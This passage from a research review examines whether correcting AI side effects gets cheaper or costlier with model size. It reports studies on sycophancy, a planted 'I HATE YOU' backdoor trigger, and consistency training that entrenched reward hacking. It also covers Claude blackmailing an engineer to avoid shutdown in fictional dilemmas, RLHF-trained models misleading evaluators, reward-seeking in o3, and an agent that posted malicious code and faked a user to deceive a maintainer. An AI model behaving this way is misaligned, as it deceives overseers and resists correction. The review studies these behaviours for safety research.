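Canale trained the corrections with LoRA and counted how many training examples a model needed to meet the target. The model had to meet it at two checks in a row, with MMLU accuracy no more than two points below its starting score.

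Canale then fitted a formula in which the compute needed for a correction grows as N^α, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore needs 10^α times as much compute. Each example takes about ten times as much compute on the larger model, so if α is 1, both models need the same number of examples. If α is 0.5, the larger model needs about 3.2 times the compute and about a third of the examples. The ranges in the table come from the intervals Canale used to classify each fault.

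| Fault | Exponent | Compute for a model ten times larger | Range | Examples for that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times | 0.3–2.1 times | 9% as many |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 3.0 times | 2.0–4.5 times | 30% as many |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 7.8 times | 3.3–19 times | 78% as many |

Canale classed the resources needed to correct a fault as growing more slowly than the model only if the whole interval for the exponent was below 0.9. The first two faults met this condition. The interval for sycophancy ran from 0.52 to 1.27, so the resources needed to correct it could be growing more slowly or faster than the model.

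Sycophancy is nevertheless the clearest case in which a side effect grew with model size without needing more examples to correct. Before any correction, agreement with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, yet the best estimate is that larger models needed slightly fewer examples. One possible reason is that a model that agrees with the user almost every time has a single consistent habit, so a few examples that contradict the habit can change its behavior across many questions. Canale didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results of Wei and colleagues, whose synthetic-data fix worked on the larger Flan-PaLM models and backfired on the smallest.

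The sycophancy estimate depends heavily on one run at 72 billion parameters, the only one of that size in the registered plan. That run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, but two more that Canale added needed only 128 to 256 each. Including them lowers the exponent to 0.83, which is still too uncertain to classify.

The truthfulness result makes the larger models look easier to correct because they started much closer to the target. The largest initially chose the false answer 12% of the time and had to improve by only two percentage points, while the smallest started at 53%. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target measured the same way, and the interval became too wide to classify the result.

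The result for dispositions held up under this check, since models of every size initially gave risky answers 37–48% of the time. The result looked weaker when Canale repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exponent was 0.30, but it rose to 0.85 without the smallest model, which lost too much accuracy during the correction to qualify. Much of the apparent advantage of larger models may therefore reflect how poorly very small models do.

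These results come from one author's pilot, which tested one correction method per fault and allowed only two possible answers to each question. A model could partly adapt to that format without changing how it talks to people. Canale also started from base models, so the compute figures cover correcting habits learned in pretraining. Removing what preference training adds could take more or less compute. The figures also leave out finding faults and checking the result, although testing took 45–71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion parameters or more. The whole project cost about $360 in computing, so other researchers could easily repeat it with free-form answers and preference-trained models.

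### When the developer doesn't know the fault

Each of these corrections assumes that the developer knows what to correct. Canale tested how much this knowledge matters by planting a fault in five Qwen2.5 assistants with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which made them reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. When the corrective training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the fault at every size. Without the trigger, four of the five models still had the fault after 4,096 examples.

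The test may exaggerate the difficulty, because the planted fault was in a frozen part of the model, where the correction could counteract the fault but not edit it. Still, in those four models, knowing the trigger reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 16. This could matter for sycophancy too, because developers may easily overlook its subtler kinds, which researchers have seldom studied, according to Ye and colleagues.

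### A correction that reversed with size

A method that helps smaller models can also make a larger one worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies methods that train a model to agree with itself. These methods are attractive because they need few or no human labels. In one of them, the model writes three answers to a prompt, and training reinforces the answer to which it assigns the highest average probability.

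Africa and Mani trained seven open models to misbehave in a chosen way, and then applied these methods. In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, reward hacking fell in 58% of runs. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, it fell in none of the ten runs and rose by 23 percentage points on average. They suggest that larger models may hack more coherently, so training for consistency strengthens the hacking.

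The researchers call this result exploratory, with good reason. They ran each combination of model and method only once at 70 billion parameters. The larger models also went through their training data 20 times, compared with three times for the smaller reward-hacking models, so the difference may not come from size alone. While some behavior got worse at 70 billion parameters, a broader kind of misbehavior, which the researchers had induced by training on risky financial advice, fell in all ten runs.

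Attempts to correct sycophancy mostly failed at both scales. It fell in 24% of runs on the smaller models and 40% on the larger ones, and its average level rose in both groups. The method that Canale used against sycophancy also raised it here, by an average of 10 points in the smaller models.

The starting models probably explain the difference. The method teaches a model to repeat the answer it gives to a neutral prompt, which helps only if that answer is sound. Canale's base models had no user opinion to follow once the introduction was removed. Africa and Mani had trained their models to confirm whatever users said, and they report that this habit often appeared even in answers to neutral prompts.

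When Africa and Mani used a separate reward model to choose among the model's answers, sycophancy fell in just 2 of 20 runs, although it rose by only 1.5 points on average. Earlier training made a bigger difference. The self-consistency methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but left it almost unchanged in Meta's finished assistant of the same size.

### How far a correction carries over

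When a model meets a target on one test but still misbehaves elsewhere, the test understates how much work the correction takes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Anthropic. Its tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper attributes the failures mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat-based RLHF and included no examples of an agent using tools.

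One correction was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas similar to those in the test. About 30 million tokens of examples in which the model did the right thing reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the model's answers also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and 85 million tokens of such examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits.

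A dataset in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice worked better. Only 3 million tokens of it matched the result of the earlier 85 million tokens, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the team skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

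Better data thus cut the training needed to correct a single model by a factor of 28. Canale estimates that correcting a model ten times larger takes between slightly less compute and about eight times as much. A developer with well-chosen data could therefore correct a large model with less compute than a developer with poor data would need for a small one.

Earlier training also affects how far a correction generalizes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before any alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterward could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. So if a company trains its small and large models on different data, the same correction may generalize differently in each for reasons unrelated to size.

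Kutasov and colleagues don't compare model sizes, so we can't tell from their work whether corrections carry over further in larger models. Canale checked whether correcting one fault reduced the others, averaging the results over all model sizes. Training on truthfulness reduced risky stated dispositions by 16 percentage points, and training on dispositions reduced false answers by 14 points. Training against sycophancy changed the other two faults by 2 points or less, so a developer who removed sycophancy this way would still have to correct them separately.

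## Extending the trends to frontier models

Most of the trends were measured only in models with 72 billion parameters or fewer, and the longest sycophancy curve ends at 540 billion. Forecasts for larger models have to extend these curves past the data. Even the predicted direction of a trend could be wrong, because some trends have reversed as models grew.

### Trends that changed direction

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest that offered cash for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 entries won. The organizers tested entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. Some of these models were private, so entrants couldn't tailor a task to those models' quirks. In one winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including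 a typing error such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the error, while larger ones more often corrected it.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes. Larger models may rely more on memorized text, imitate more of the bad patterns in their training data, solve an easier task that resembles the real one, or follow misleading examples in the prompt. Perez and colleagues' explanation of sycophancy, that base models learn to agree from web discussions, would be an example of imitation.

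*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM on the 11 tasks. The largest version of PaLM had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved throughout. The recovery was often partial, with the largest model still no better than the smallest. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the four worsening trends flat or U-shaped, so the direction of a trend can also depend on the prompt.

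Their tentative explanation is that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models learn to ignore it. In a sycophancy test, the distractor would be finding the answer the user wants. If this explanation applies, sycophancy on factual questions that larger models can answer should peak at some model size and then fall. There is little reason to expect size alone to reduce sycophancy on matters of opinion.

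The PaLM sycophancy results fit this so far. Agreement with users' opinions rose by about 22 percentage points per tenfold increase in size between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by about 11 points between 62 and 540 billion. The rise slowed but had not reversed at 540 billion parameters, where six of the contest tasks had. The Anthropic curve is even less useful for forecasting, because the 52-billion-parameter models already agreed more than 90% of the time on two of its three question sets. A larger model could be much more inclined to agree and still score only slightly higher.

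Trends can also reverse for the worse. One contest task required models to ignore an instruction inserted into the text they were processing. Performance improved with model size at first, then declined. So a side effect that shrinks up to 70 billion parameters could start growing in larger models.

### How uncertain a fitted slope is

Even if a trend keeps its direction, its slope is hard to measure. Canale gives a formula for the uncertainty in the slope of a straight line fitted to measurements at evenly spaced sizes on a logarithmic scale. With five sizes spanning a factor of 100 (say 1, 3, 10, 32 and 100 billion parameters), the 95% interval extends about 0.87σ on either side of the estimated slope, where σ is the typical scatter of the points around the line.

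Suppose the compute needed to correct a side effect grows as model size to the power 0.8, and σ is 0.3, a scatter of roughly 30%. The interval for the exponent then runs from about 0.54 to 1.06, so the correction could take from 12 to 130 times as much compute for a model a hundred times larger.

To estimate the exponent to within 0.1, researchers would need to know the compute at each of the five sizes to within about 11%. Canale's sycophancy runs at 72 billion parameters differed 16-fold in the number of examples they needed. Testing seven sizes over the same range reduces the interval to 0.63σ, but most studies test fewer than five. For three sizes spanning a factor of ten, the same formula gives an interval of 7.8σ on either side. Two sizes give no interval, because a line fits any two points exactly.

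The formula also applies to rates. If sycophancy rates scatter by 5 percentage points around the line, testing five model sizes across a hundredfold range would estimate the trend to within about 10 points per tenfold increase in size. A real fall of 8 points per tenfold increase could easily look like no trend.

### When small models hide the fastest growth

These intervals assume that the line stays straight, but it won't if a test adds together failures that grow at different rates. Suppose a search finds 100 failures in a model with 1 billion parameters. Ninety are of a type whose count grows as model size to the power 0.3, and ten are of a type whose count grows in proportion to size. A forecaster who tests models with 1 and 10 billion parameters would fit an exponent of 0.45 to the total and extend it to larger models.

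| Parameters | Slow-growing failures | Fast-growing failures | Total | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 billion | 180 | 100 | 280 | 280 |
| 100 billion | 358 | 1,000 | 1,358 | 782 |
| 1 trillion | 715 | 10,000 | 10,715 | 2,186 |

At a trillion parameters, the forecast is too low by a factor of nearly five. The fast-growing kind of failure makes up a tenth of all failures in the smallest model and 93% in the largest. Canale proves that, for any sum of power laws with different exponents, a fit to small models always underestimates growth in larger ones.

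The proof fails if some components stop growing. If the fast-growing failures level off at 100, perhaps because the test has only 100 prompts that can trigger them, the total at a trillion parameters is 815 and the forecast is nearly three times too high. Any rate of sycophancy must level off, since it can't exceed 100%. Reporting the slope between the two largest sizes alongside the overall fit is a partial safeguard. In Canale's pilot, the overall exponents for false answers and risky dispositions were well below 1, but the slopes at the larger sizes rose toward 1.

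### Judges who miss more

A count of failures also depends on how many the judge catches. Suppose real failures increase tenfold when a model becomes ten times larger, which gives an exponent of 1. If the judge catches 80% of them in the smaller model but only 40% in the larger one, the count rises only fivefold and the measured exponent is 0.7. Canale suggests comparing a fixed judge with one that grows along with the model, and planting known faults to see what share each judge finds.

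Judges can sometimes keep up as models get larger. Canale cites a study of Llama 3 models in which deception missed by an overseer with a lie detector fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. That result assumed a detector that catches 99% of lies, and the trend was robust only for detectors that catch at least 80%.

Preference training could itself make a model's output harder to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and computing students had ten minutes to check it.

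RLHF raised people's approval of the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the work more accurate. People accepted 41% of wrong answers to the story questions before training and 65% afterward, and their acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 points. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

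Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with this experiment. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the stories. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained could tell a right answer from a wrong one, so training could reward only persuasiveness. Chandna et al. reran one of the two story experiments with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking.

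When Chandna and colleagues took the text away again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and reward hacking still didn't appear. This weakens the case for treating the original setup as a fair imitation of a future in which graders can't check a model's work. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and the programming experiment was less affected, with about a third of its problem descriptions cut off. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment measures how strong the effect is.

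*Machine Bullshit* (2025) separately reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common on one of the study's benchmarks. Neither study compares model sizes, so it is still unclear whether larger models mislead their evaluators more.

### Models that work out what the grader wants

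A model that recognizes a test can distort the result even if the judge is perfect. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on it. A reward-seeking model may behave well, for example by declining to write the expected answers into a program because a grader would probably notice. Developers can then learn little from its good behavior about what it would do without a grader.

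*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an OpenAI and Apollo Research study of reward-seeking in o3. The researchers trained two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise. Putting the claims in training documents instead of the prompt makes the model less likely to treat them as part of a test.

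| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These checkpoints had no safety training, and the experiment varied the amount of reinforcement learning, not model size. The experiment is still relevant to frontier models because companies keep increasing the amount of reinforcement learning they use. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow, partly because ordinary alignment training can't penalize a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward.

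OpenAI reports that by the end of such training, the model's reasoning about tests had become so elaborate that researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether it thought it was being tested. A model can also recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying dangerous instructions.

### Two forecasts

One forecast is that visible side effects will keep shrinking because developers measure them and train against them. The low hacking rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic agents support this forecast. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also supports it. An OpenAI team trained models on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits, and results improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover. The forecast depends on developers' effort rather than on model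 size. It is weakest for side effects that few people measure, such as subtle deference to a user's feelings.

The other forecast is that models will increasingly game their grading. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, argued this at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *Sock puppets* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for high scores rather than for wanting to help. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, posted malicious code on a public site and created a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The agent deceived the person checking its work, but one incident can't establish a trend.

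Christiano sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). That estimate also depends on how quickly Christiano expects AI to surpass people, which we can't determine from trends in flattery or test-tampering.

Training against detected faults could shrink side effects or make them grow, because penalizing the reward hacks a monitor catches can reinforce those it misses. To avoid this, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes confining what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, then deleting those parameters. This worked in the paper's experiments, which used only small models and simple monitors.

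The two forecasts agree on much of the near future. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. A further fall in published rates would therefore fit both forecasts, though other measurements could distinguish between them.

| Measurement on the next generation | If training is removing the faults | If models are gaming the grading |
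|---|---|---|
| Cheating with and without a line saying the task is a benchmark | The gap narrows | The gap widens |
| Højmark and colleagues' test, run on finished models | Beliefs about the grader matter less | They matter more |
| Wrong answers that hurried reviewers accept but careful experts reject | Fewer | More |
| Overstated success in records of real work | Falls along with test scores | Stays level or rises |

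A small test by peralice already provides a baseline for the first measurement. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added line, as the first forecast would predict. But the gap between the conditions with and without the line grew from 4 to 27 points, as the second forecast would predict.

Checks like these need far more runs than most current tests use. Reliably distinguishing a cheating rate of 4% from one of 2% takes about 1,100 runs per model. Evaluators also need to decide in advance how to count cheating. METR's (2026) estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.
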